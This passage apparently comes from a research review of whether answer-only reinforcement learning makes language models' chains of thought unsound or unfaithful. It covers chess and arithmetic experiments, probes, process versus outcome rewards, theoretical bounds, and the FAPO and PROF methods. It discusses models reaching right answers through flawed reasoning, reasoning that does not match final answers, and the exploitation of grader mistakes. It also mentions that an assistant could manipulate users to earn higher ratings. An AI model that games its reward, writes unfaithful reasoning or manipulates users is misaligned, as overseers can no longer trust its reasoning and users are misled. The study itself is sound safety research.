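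The win-rate figures partly reflect missing estimates. If a model gives no estimate for a move, Kim and colleagues count this as an error of 100 points. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the average error reached 100 points and consistency fell to zero, most likely because the model had stopped writing win rates. Kim and colleagues interpret the Llama model's 31.2% consistency as meaning that nearly 70% of its moves contradict its own analysis, but some of those moves may have come from chains with no usable estimates.

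Leaving estimates out still makes a chain less useful to a reader, but it is a different failure from writing false ones. It is also unsurprising, because the first stage had taught the models to fill in a form with numbers they could estimate only poorly, and the reward for moves gave them no incentive to continue.

Kim and colleagues also trained models on moves without the first stage and had three language models rate the resulting free-form chains. At equal accuracy, Qwen3-8B's chains scored 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for VPS. But the judges had instructions to reward specific details such as win rates, which the VPS format always requires, and, on two of the four criteria, to ignore whether the numbers were accurate. The ratings therefore measure the completeness of the analyses more than their soundness.

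### Rewarding claims that the engine can check

VPS adds a reward for each kind of claim in the chain. The fixed format lets a simple program find the claims and compare them with the rules of chess or with Stockfish's analysis. The total reward is

reward = format + quality of the move + λ Σ wₖrₖ

where rₖ is the score for claims of kind k, from 0 to 1, wₖ is its weight and λ, which Kim and colleagues set to 1, balances reasoning against the move. A win rate within 0.1 points of the engine's earns full credit, one that is 10 or more points off earns nothing, and one that is 5 points off earns about half.

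Some claims are much harder to get right than others, so the weights change during training. If μₖ is the model's recent average score on claims of kind k, the weight for that kind is proportional to exp((1 − μₖ)/T), where T controls how strongly the weights favor the kinds with the lowest scores. No weight can fall far below a set minimum of 0.05. The model quickly learned to recognize checks, and their weight fell from one seventh to that minimum within 20 steps. Predicting how the game would continue remained difficult, and its weight rose to 0.24.

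Both models matched the accuracy of GRPO on moves alone, and the claims in their reasoning were better than after the first stage. Because Stockfish's analyses were computed in advance, each training step took only about 3% longer. Using GPT-4o-mini to grade the reasoning chains instead took about 25% more time and produced chains that independent judges rated lower. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini rewarded a style of thinking out loud.

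VPS also made the final move depend more on the chain of reasoning. When the researchers replaced the move in a chain's conclusion with another candidate, the final move changed in 83.6% of positions, compared with 57.8% after GRPO on moves alone. When they reordered the win rates, the final move changed in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% after GRPO. But the reasoning was still far from sound. Qwen3-8B's win rates were off by 22 points on average, and it described captures correctly only 61.5% of the time.

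In another chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the effect of reinforcement learning on reasoning depended on the supervised training that came first. When a model with 7 billion parameters was first trained on best moves alone, reinforcement learning led it to write reasoning that was inconsistent with its chosen move. When the model was first trained on sequences of several moves, its reasoning remained consistent with the move and it played about equally well. Yu and colleagues also found that the way a model reasoned before reinforcement learning affected what happened to its chains.

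### The same comparison in arithmetic

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment on GSM8K's grade-school word problems with Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. This time they checked whether each calculation in the chain was correct and whether the final answer matched the chain's conclusion (all figures in percent):

| Training | Right answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches chain |
|---|---|---|---|
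| Written solutions only | 44.6 | 63.8 | 82.1 |
| Then GRPO on answers | 76.0 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Then VPS | 76.3 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

After GRPO on answers, 76.0% of the answers were right, but only 62.1% matched the chain. So at least 13.9% of all responses, or 18% of those with right answers, had a right answer that did not match the chain. The model may have corrected a mistake without writing the correction down, or found the answer some other way.

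According to the abstract, this training also made the arithmetic worse, but here the share of correct calculations rose slightly. The share fell from 66.9% to 61.8% when the researchers started from the base version of the same model. Consistency fell in both cases, so the evidence that the reasoning chains became less consistent with the answers is stronger than the evidence that the arithmetic got worse.

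### Looking for errors inside OLMo

Training might improve a model's internal processing without improving the reasoning chain it writes. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for such a change in an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters. They examined 13 checkpoints saved during RLVR, from step 200 to step 2,600.

The researchers took GSM8K problems that the model had solved and planted a mistake early in the reasoning chain, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers in a calculation. The model then wrote the rest. For each version, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the chain contains a planted mistake. They measured the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random faulty chain above a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

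When the mistake was an added 3, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 versions, a range smaller than the statistical uncertainty. AUROC was also flat for two other kinds of mistake. Meanwhile, first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

To check that the method could detect change, Bangera and Gupta trained similar probes to distinguish early versions of the model from late ones. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but were close to chance at the intermediate steps. Training had apparently changed how the model produced its answer much more than how it processed the intermediate steps.

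Here accuracy rose and the reasoning didn't get worse, but this measure of the reasoning didn't improve. It may have had little room to improve. When the researchers used more chains and examined every layer, a probe at the sixth layer reached a nearly perfect average AUROC of 0.983, with almost no difference between the versions they compared. Any change during the first 200 steps of training would also have gone unnoticed, because the first version had already completed them.

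The probe also tests only whether information about a mistake is present, not whether the model uses it. Counting how often each version recovers from a planted mistake would test its reasoning more directly. Bangera and Gupta limit their conclusion to one model and one task, and the improvement they set out to explain was small. When the model always chose its most likely token, accuracy on 200 problems rose by only 2 points (four problems) between the first and last versions.

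### Small models and short problems

None of the three studies tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters. In Yu and colleagues' results, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low sufficiency and low causal importance on most tasks. With 7 billion parameters, sufficiency generally rose, but causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks.

In chess, a larger model size seems to have delayed the decline but not prevented it. Win-rate error passed 90 points by step 80 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, by step 100 for one with 4 billion and by step 200 for Qwen3-8B. The earlier table shows a much lower error for Qwen3-8B, presumably because it was measured sooner in training.

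The choice of tasks may matter more than model size. A model can often solve a small grid puzzle without writing out any steps, and it may be able to find a strong chess move the same way. A hard contest problem usually takes many steps, and a model that skips them will rarely get the answer. This could explain why Wen and colleagues found a greater number of sound reasoning chains on AIME after training a 32-billion-parameter model on answers, and why both measures used by Yu and colleagues rose on difficult MATH problems.

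Much larger models also write chains of thought that they don't need to reach their answers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) examined DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. Probes could predict the model's answer from its activations well before the text stated one, and forcing the model to answer early often produced the same choice as the full chain.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that several families of reasoning models typically switch from temporary guesses to a stable answer well before the chain ends, often in a single step. Ending the chain at that switch shortened it by up to 55% with little effect on accuracy. In such cases only the steps after the switch contribute little to the answer, and the earlier steps may matter a great deal.

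*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the larger models, when the network settled on an answer was less closely tied to when that answer appeared in the chain of thought.

These findings come from finished models, so they don't establish that rewarding answers caused the gap. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tracked vision-language models during reinforcement learning and found that their chains of thought generally became less faithful as training went on.

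If chains of thought get worse when a model can answer correctly without them, larger models should be at risk on more tasks, because they can answer more questions directly. Researchers could test this by measuring a model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought before training, then checking whether the chains get worse mainly on tasks where the two accuracies are close.

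## Feedback on answers compared with feedback on steps

Under an outcome reward, a model's chain of reasoning can get worse without lowering the reward, so an obvious remedy is to give feedback on the steps as well. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI compared the two kinds of feedback before RLVR became common. Theorists later studied how much a learner could ever infer about the steps from answers alone.

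### Grade-school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right answers whose reasoning contains a wrong step. Trace error is therefore a rate of false positives. Human raters checked 200 solutions with right answers from each model, with two raters per solution.

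The researchers gave feedback on answers by sampling 96 solutions to each training problem, fine-tuning the model on those with right answers, and repeating the cycle. The only human reasoning this model had to learn from was five worked examples in its prompt. They gave feedback on steps by training the model to imitate human-written solutions.

They also trained two reward models, which score a solution after every step. One learned from answers alone to predict whether the solution would end correctly. The other learned from human labels on 1,560 solutions to predict whether the steps so far were correct. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with the help of a reward model's scores:

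| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores of answer-trained reward model | Same reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
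| Human solutions, then scores of answer-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then scores of step-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the model trained on right answers was almost as accurate as the one trained on human solutions, but its trace error was much higher. In one of its false positives, the problem is to find how many face masks someone uses in 2 days if he uses 6 a day. The model writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the right answer, 12.

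The answer-trained reward model came surprisingly close to the step-trained one. Training a language model on the reward model's scores, rather than directly on right answers, cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels. The reward model's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77%.

Some of that difference is expected, because a solution that goes wrong at its fourth step has the answer label "wrong" from the first step on, and a reward model given only the first three steps can't predict the error. But Uesato and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at the last step. They suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. Bad steps rarely led to right answers on these problems, so answer labels were a good substitute for step labels. GRPO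 favors sound chains under the same condition, α greater than β.

The trace error rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If a solution counts as faulty only when both raters found an error, the drop from 12.4% to 5.5% becomes a slight rise, from 2.1% to 2.6%. If it counts as faulty when either rater found one, the drop is from 22.8% to 8.4%. The improvement therefore came from steps that one rater accepted and the other didn't, and some of these may have been unclear rather than false.

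Uesato and colleagues also warn that mathematics may be a special case. A wrong step usually spoils a calculation, but in other fields bad behavior can improve the outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to score manipulation highly.

### Choosing among solutions to harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison at OpenAI, using the base version of GPT-4 and the harder competition problems in MATH. They trained reward models but left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. To test each reward model, they used it for best-of-N selection and had a program check the chosen solution's answer.

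The step-trained reward model was trained on 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions, which people labeled positive, negative or neutral. It scores a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The answer-trained reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the step-trained model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

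The step-trained model scored 72.9% on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent for GPT-4 to have seen, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting. The answer-trained model did worse than majority voting in calculus, chemistry and physics.

These two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the answer check had also labeled false positives as correct. To separate the effects, Lightman and colleagues used their large step-trained model as a stand-in for human labelers. They trained three series of small reward models on identical solutions, with different labels:

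- The large model's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake, gave the best results.
- Its verdict on the solution as a whole came second.
- A check of the final answer came last.

The second and third series differ mainly in how they treat false positives, so the gap between them shows how much damage false positives do. The gap between the first and second series shows the value of knowing where a solution goes wrong. In a faulty ten-step solution, the position of the first mistake provides at most 3.3 bits of information beyond the fact that the solution is wrong.

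Lightman and colleagues think the second series represents outcome feedback more fairly, because MATH may have an unusual number of false positives. That makes sense for a general comparison, but RLVR on mathematics usually relies on the same kind of answer check that came last.

The 78.2% doesn't measure how many of the chosen solutions had sound reasoning, since the program graded only their answers. The human labelers also saw mostly persuasive solutions with wrong answers. This made labeling efficient, because each of these solutions was certain to contain a mistake that the reward model had missed. But selecting for wrong answers leaves out false positives, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

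### What later work has changed

DeepSeek-R1-Zero later made large gains from an outcome reward alone, and DeepSeek found that process rewards weren't worth their extra computation. This is compatible with the results of Lightman and colleagues, who never trained a model against their reward models. Only a model in training can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. More recent measurements of the steps resemble those of Uesato and colleagues. On GSM8K, Kim and colleagues' process reward left accuracy almost unchanged but made the calculations much more reliable.

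Newer work also explains when a judge trained on answers will learn to assess steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a judge that writes its own chain of thought before predicting whether a solution succeeds. The paper derives a lower limit on how much information about the steps that chain must contain:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to the judge's errors − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the correctness of every step is known

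Suppose that half of the solutions are sound and the judge's predictions are wrong 10% of the time. If unsound solutions always fail, the limit is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits. If 30% of the unsound solutions reach the right answer anyway, the limit is 0.93 − 0.47 − 0.44 = 0.02 bits. In the second case, the judge may still be examining the steps, but its accuracy is no longer evidence that it is.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a reward model on both step labels and answer labels. The model estimates the chance that each step breaks a valid chain and the chance that it repairs a broken one, then carries these estimates forward to the chain's final state. Step labels train the estimates directly, and answer labels train them through the final state. This handles chains in which a later step corrects a mistake. But a chain that reaches the right answer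 despite an uncorrected mistake would still mislead training, because the answer label would lower the estimated chance that the mistaken step broke the chain or raise the estimated chance that a later step repaired it.

### Inferring the steps from the total

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that under certain conditions, learning from outcomes takes little more data than learning from step rewards. In the paper's main setting, a fixed model has already written a collection of solutions. Every step earns a reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. One learner sees the reward for each step, and the other sees only the sum.

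An invented example shows how the second learner can manage. A solution starts with step A or B and ends with step C or D. The learner has seen these totals:

- A then C: 0.9
- A then D: 0.6
- B then C: 0.5

A must be worth 0.4 more than B, and C must be worth 0.3 more than D, so the learner can predict 0.2 for B then D without having seen it. It can't tell how much of the 0.9 came from A and how much from C, because adding 0.1 to both first steps and subtracting 0.1 from both second steps changes none of the totals. The learner doesn't need to know this to choose the best solution, since that depends only on the totals.

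Jia and colleagues do the same on a larger scale. They fit step rewards to the observed totals by least squares, then pass the fitted rewards to any algorithm that expects step rewards. For a new model, the gap between its true average total and the estimated one is at most a constant times

H^1.5 × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

where H is the number of steps, N the number of solutions in the data, M the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often the data contain that step in that situation.

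Importantly, C refers to single steps. Suppose solutions have 20 steps with two options each, both options are equally common in the data, and the new model always takes the first. If a situation doesn't record earlier choices, each step the new model takes is only twice as common under that model as in the data, so C is 2. The whole solution is 2²⁰ times as common, or about a million times. A simpler analysis would need the data to cover whole solutions, so the amount of data required would grow exponentially with their length. In the bound of Jia and colleagues, doubling the length multiplies the data needed by eight, as long as C stays the same.

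"Little more data" is still a loose description, because the theorem ignores factors that grow like a power of the length, and H³ is a million for 100 steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims a smaller gap for training verifiers, with step labels reducing the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/ln n for a chain of n steps. If the unknown constant in the formula is 1, that factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The theorem allows a gap of this size.

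The theorem also assumes that someone has already collected suitable data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that have to explore for themselves, and constructs a problem that is easy with feedback on every step but not with feedback on outcomes alone.

### Two errors that cancel

For the theorem to be about reasoning, the step rewards would have to measure whether each step is sound. Their sum would then have to equal the outcome reward. Take the calculation 7 × 6 + 60, and give each correct step a reward of 0.5:

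| First step | Second step | Sum of step rewards | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 6 = 42 | 42 + 60 = 102 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 × 6 = 42 | 42 + 60 = 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 × 6 = 44 | 44 + 60 = 104 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 × 6 = 44 | 44 + 60 = 102 | 0 | 1 |

No other fixed values for a right or wrong step would work either. The first three rows imply that the fourth should total 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, but its outcome reward is 1.

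Feedback on answers can still favor the correct first step on average. If the second step goes wrong in 10% of chains, regardless of the first step, chains that start with 42 end in the right answer 90% of the time, while chains that start with 44 do so only 10% of the time. A learner would therefore come to prefer 42, but it would have no reason to prefer the chain in the first row to the one in the fourth.

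The assumption can also be met by giving every step except the last a reward of zero and the last step the whole outcome reward. The theorem allows this because a step's reward can depend on everything written before it. The step rewards then always add up to the outcome reward, but the incorrect step 44 + 60 = 102 earns a 1. The theorem applies here, though it guarantees only that the learner can find right answers.

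Jia and colleagues also analyze step scores based on how often continuations of a partial solution succeed. They prove that a step's advantage, which is the change in success rate at that step, can serve as a process reward because maximizing it leads to the same best model as maximizing the outcome. Using the success rates themselves as step rewards can lead to a worse model.

Suppose the first step in the example also goes wrong 10% of the time. The success rate is then 82% at the start, 90% after 42 and 10% after 44. The two chains that reach 102 get these scores:

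- For the sound chain, +0.08 for 7 × 6 = 42 and +0.10 for 42 + 60 = 102, a total of 0.18.
- For the chain with two errors, −0.72 for 7 × 6 = 44 and +0.90 for 44 + 60 = 102, also a total of 0.18.

The false addition gets the highest score of the four steps. Process rewards like this one score each step using only information from final answers, so they can't distinguish a correction from a second error that cancels the first.

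### Why early steps are hard to judge

Even when errors don't cancel, a chain can earn a high total step reward and still be unsound, because a single false step breaks the proof. A chain with 99 correct steps and one false one earns 99% of the possible step rewards but doesn't prove its answer. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, points out that a model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, independently, produces a fully correct chain only 37% of the time. Of 50 chains that a language model wrote for GSM8K, 16% earned at least 80% of the possible step rewards but reached a wrong answer.

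Emadi's main result concerns the distance between a step and the outcome. He describes a partial solution by its meaning and ignores its wording. Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad start, because a good start can still go wrong and a bad one can recover. If at most a share η of the difference survives each step, telling from outcomes alone whether step t of H was good or bad takes at least

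n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H − t) × Δ²)

outcomes. Here ε is the total probability of error that we accept, and Δ² measures how much the two possibilities differ immediately after step t.

Suppose a partial solution is either valid or invalid, and each step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other. Emadi's formula then gives η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. With Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, judging a step takes at least 67 outcomes if 10 steps follow it, about 300,000 if 50 follow it, and more than 10 billion if 100 follow it.

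For a fixed number of outcomes, the formula gives a critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which a step can be judged. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, this horizon is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 and 32 steps for η = 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds only 6.6 steps when η is 0.9.

Sampling more responses to the same question helps less when their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of ρ, W responses are equivalent to only W/(1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 on GSM8K, which makes a group of 16 equivalent to about 1.9 independent responses. But separate samples from a fixed model on one fixed question are independent, so this correlation presumably reflects differences in difficulty between questions. If so, extra responses still help to evaluate a step in a given question, but they add less to what a model learns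 across questions. This is consistent with the toy world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, where many small groups worked better than a few large ones.

Emadi says that the theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply to his setting, because coverage gets exponentially worse as chains get longer. The results also differ in what the learner uses. Emadi's bound counts only final outcomes. A learner that could recognize when two differently worded partial solutions mean the same thing could work backward from the end. It could first find which late positions usually succeed, then which earlier steps lead to them, and so on back to the start. Each comparison would span only one step, which would avoid the exponential loss.

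Recognizing equivalent positions is the hard part for a language model. Jia and colleagues note that when each token is an action and the situation is all the text so far, coverage of single steps is practically the same as coverage of whole chains. The guarantee for learning from outcomes and the corresponding guarantee for step rewards then both require an enormous amount of data.

Intermediate checks shorten the distance a signal has to travel. Emadi proves that even spacing is best if all steps blur the signal equally. With a critical horizon of 32 steps, a chain of 100 needs at least three intermediate checks, one about every 25 steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) derives that the number of training samples needed to learn a chain grows only slightly faster than the chain's length if a process reward gives credit for the correct beginning of a failed solution.

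### What the training record leaves open

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) ask in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* whether more data from the same checker could expose the errors it accepts. They assume the checker accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. The training record may contain all the questions, responses and rewards, and even the model's weights.

The proof compares two scenarios with the same model, questions, checker and random draws. Every accepted response is correct in the first, but some are incorrect in the second.

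1. The model writes the same first response in both worlds, and the checker gives it the same reward.
2. The algorithm therefore makes the same update, and the model writes the same next response.
3. By repetition, the two records stay identical for the whole of training.
4. Any alarm computed from the record sounds in both worlds or in neither. It is therefore either a false alarm in the first or a missed error in the second.

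By the same reasoning, no method that uses only the record is guaranteed to identify which accepted responses are wrong. Nor is any such method guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer, because the two sets could be swapped in a third world.

The result applies to reasoning if a response counts as correct only when its answer is right and its chain is sound. Under this definition, a program that never misjudges an answer is still an imperfect checker, because it gives false positives when an unsound chain reaches the right answer. Better programs could stop rejecting right answers, but even one that compared answers perfectly would accept 7 × 6 = 44 followed by 44 + 60 = 102, where two errors cancel to give the right answer.

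Anyone who reads that chain can see the mistakes. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can rule out some of the possible worlds, in which case their argument may no longer apply. Knowing that 7 × 6 is 42 is an example of such knowledge, and it comes from outside the rewards. A pre-trained model has a great deal of this knowledge in its weights. But using the model to judge its own chains assumes that its judgment is right, and a reward for answers can't confirm that assumption.

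Moya and colleagues also study when accepted errors spread. In their simplest case, a model chooses between one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response. Whichever accepted response starts out more likely increases its share, so the prior determines the result. In a slightly more complex simulation, correctness improved when errors initially made up 10% of accepted responses. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The reward kept rising in all three cases.

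### Auditing some of the accepted responses

The missing information can come from audits, in which someone checks whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues lower the probability of the errors that the audits find. Before applying this correction, they remove any part of it that would slow the growth of the reward. They prove that if the audits cover all the errors and the correction is strong enough, accepted errors become rarer and correct responses more common at that point in training.

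They tested this with Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, so if the right output was 58213, it would also accept 47913. Each question came with a hint that had the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% incorrect responses that the checker accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected.

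| Training | Accepted by the checker | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with audits of all accepted responses | – | 97.2% |
| GRPO with audits of a quarter of them | – | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the responses was almost as good as auditing all of them, probably because the errors were so alike. Nearly any audited error would be a copied hint, and making one copy less likely makes the others less likely too. Mang and colleagues found six types of false positives in mathematics, which suggests that those errors are more varied, so a small sample might miss some types. The audits in this experiment were also always right, whereas the raters in the study by Uesato and colleagues often disagreed about the steps of grade-school problems.

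Auditing reasoning at the scale of current training would take a lot of work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during its training. If half of them had right answers, auditing a quarter of those would mean checking about 670,000 chains, nearly nine times the number of solutions that OpenAI's labelers worked through. Programs or other models would have to do most of that checking, and their mistakes would become part of the reward.

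## Rewards that also grade the reasoning

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek avoided process rewards because a model can exploit the grader's mistakes, steps are hard to define, and grading takes extra computation. Several groups, including DeepSeek, have since used graders to reward reasoning during training.

### Counting the flawed solutions

Ding, Zhang and colleagues first estimated in *FAPO* (2025) how many false positives a grader would have to catch. They sampled solutions to math problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-1.7B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3-70B, then used Qwen3-32B to check the reasoning in those with right answers. It flagged flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of these solutions, depending on which model wrote them.

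False positives were much more common on problems that a model rarely solved than on problems that it usually solved, so Ding and colleagues expected them to become less common as a model learned. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose while the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. The earlier pattern came from comparing easy and hard problems, not from following one problem through training. The single-question calculation also predicts a constant share.

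Ding and colleagues then tried giving false positives the same reward as wrong answers. The model learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher score on AIME 2024. They conclude that false positives help early in training, when the model can't yet write a sound solution, and hurt later, when they compete with sound ones.

### A penalty that grows with the model's ability

Their method, flawed-aware policy optimization (FAPO), gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a false positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. If a share α of the group is sound and a share β is wrong, the mean is α − β. A false positive therefore has a positive advantage as long as wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and a negative one as soon as sound solutions are in the majority of the two. For two invented groups of eight, the advantages are:

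| Group | Sound solution | False positive | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

An ordinary outcome reward would give the false positives in the second group +0.58, the same as the sound solutions. FAPO makes the switch separately for each question, so it may encourage flawed solutions to hard questions while discouraging them on easy ones.

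The early encouragement may matter less than the argument suggests. Ding and colleagues also varied when the penalty begins, and the earliest start they tried worked best. Without any penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1. It scored 34.6 when the penalty began once sound solutions were twice as common as wrong answers, 36.8 when the two were equally common, and 39.6 when sound solutions were half as common.

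FAPO needs an accurate, fast detector, and Qwen3-32B is too slow to check every solution during training. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct found 97.9% of the false positives in a test set, but about three in ten of the solutions it flagged had sound reasoning. It flagged trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction.

Ding and colleagues trained this small model to do better, using solutions in which Qwen3-32B had marked the first mistake. A yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck, just like a multiple-choice answer, so they also rewarded the detector for finding the right place. If it correctly flags a solution, it earns

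reward = 1 − |predicted step − true step| / number of steps

If the first mistake in a ten-step solution is in step 4, a detector that names step 6 earns 0.8. It earns 1 for passing a sound solution and −1 for a wrong verdict on whether a solution is sound. The trained detector found 91.4% of the false positives, and 87.5% of its flags were right. Both figures are slightly better than Qwen3-32B's.

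### What FAPO gained

The largest model they trained was Qwen2.5-32B. GPQA-Diamond, in the last row, is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. The flawed share is the percentage of right answers that Qwen3-32B judged to have flawed reasoning.

| Test | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, GRPO | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 | 15.5 | 7.1 |
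| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 | 53.1 | 45.7 | 42.0 |

Accuracy on a set of programming problems also rose, from 28.6% to 33.6%, although the training was all mathematics.

The gains in accuracy are better established than the gains in soundness. Qwen3-32B supplied the labels for the detector and also graded the result, so the trained model may have learned only to avoid the mistakes that Qwen3-32B can detect. Ding and colleagues had people check 20 right answers per test from each model. They found 15 false positives among the 60 answers from GRPO and 9 among the 60 from FAPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test where guessing is easy, flawed reasoning remained common in both the automated and human checks.

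This definition of a flaw may also discourage self-correction. A solution counts as flawed if any step is invalid, and the detector looks for the earliest mistake. Ding and colleagues say that an answer that depends on long self-correction can also count as a kind of false positive, and FAPO's responses became shorter as the model relied less on correcting itself. A reader might be happy with reasoning that includes a mistake and its correction. DeepSeek-R1-Zero increasingly went back over its steps as it improved, and a harsher penalty might suppress that behavior.

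### Dropping doubtful solutions before training

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, keep the grader's score out of the reward. Their method, the process consistency filter (PROF), uses the score only to choose which responses to train on:

1. The model writes more responses than training needs, for example 16 when it needs 8.
2. A process reward model scores each step, and the program averages the scores over each response.
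3. The program ranks the right answers separately from the wrong ones. It keeps the right answers with the highest averages and balances the numbers of right and wrong as far as possible.
4. GRPO trains on the selected responses with an ordinary outcome reward.

One version picks wrong answers at random. Another keeps those with the lowest averages, so that training doesn't punish a response whose reasoning was mostly good.

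Ye and colleagues want to remove false positives such as one response to a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One coin is counterfeit and has the wrong weight, and the task is to find the smallest number of weighings on a balance that will identify it. The response weighs the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins and draws conclusions from which side is heavier. But genuine coins would weigh 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, so a tilt toward the 8 gram side gives no information about the counterfeit. The response still gives the right answer, two weighings.

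In a test of the filter on 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Anthropic's model Claude read the ones with right answers and judged 26.28% of those flawed. Dropping the lower-scoring half removed 65.88% of the flawed responses.

The filter is only moderately selective, since dropping half of the solutions at random would have removed 50% of the flawed ones. It lowers the flawed share from 26% to about 18%, and roughly two thirds of the solutions it drops are fine. This is tolerable because dropping a good solution wastes only the computing time used to produce it.

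Ye and colleagues compared PROF with ordinary GRPO and with adding the grader's average score to the reward. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks, in percent:

| Starting model | GRPO | Score added to reward | PROF, filtering right answers | PROF, filtering right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
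| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

PROF's advantage is small and depends on which version is used. For the Llama model, whose responses differ more from those the grader was trained on, filtering wrong answers as well as correct ones lowered accuracy below that of plain GRPO.

Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 8% of the trained GRPO model's correct answers on the test problems, and in 6% of the PROF model's. If the earlier 26% is comparable, ordinary GRPO achieved most of the improvement without any grader. That agrees with Wen and colleagues but contradicts Ding and colleagues, who saw the flawed share stay near 30% when they trained the same base model on answers alone. The two groups used different judges and different problems, and either difference could explain the conflict. With results this inconsistent, the gap of two percentage points between GRPO and PROF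 is weak evidence that PROF's reasoning is better.

### Credit for the steps before the first mistake

FAPO and PROF act on flawed solutions with right answers, while the method in *Save the Good Prefix* acts only on responses with wrong answers. A process reward model finds the first incorrect step, and the steps before it earn half the reward of a right answer.

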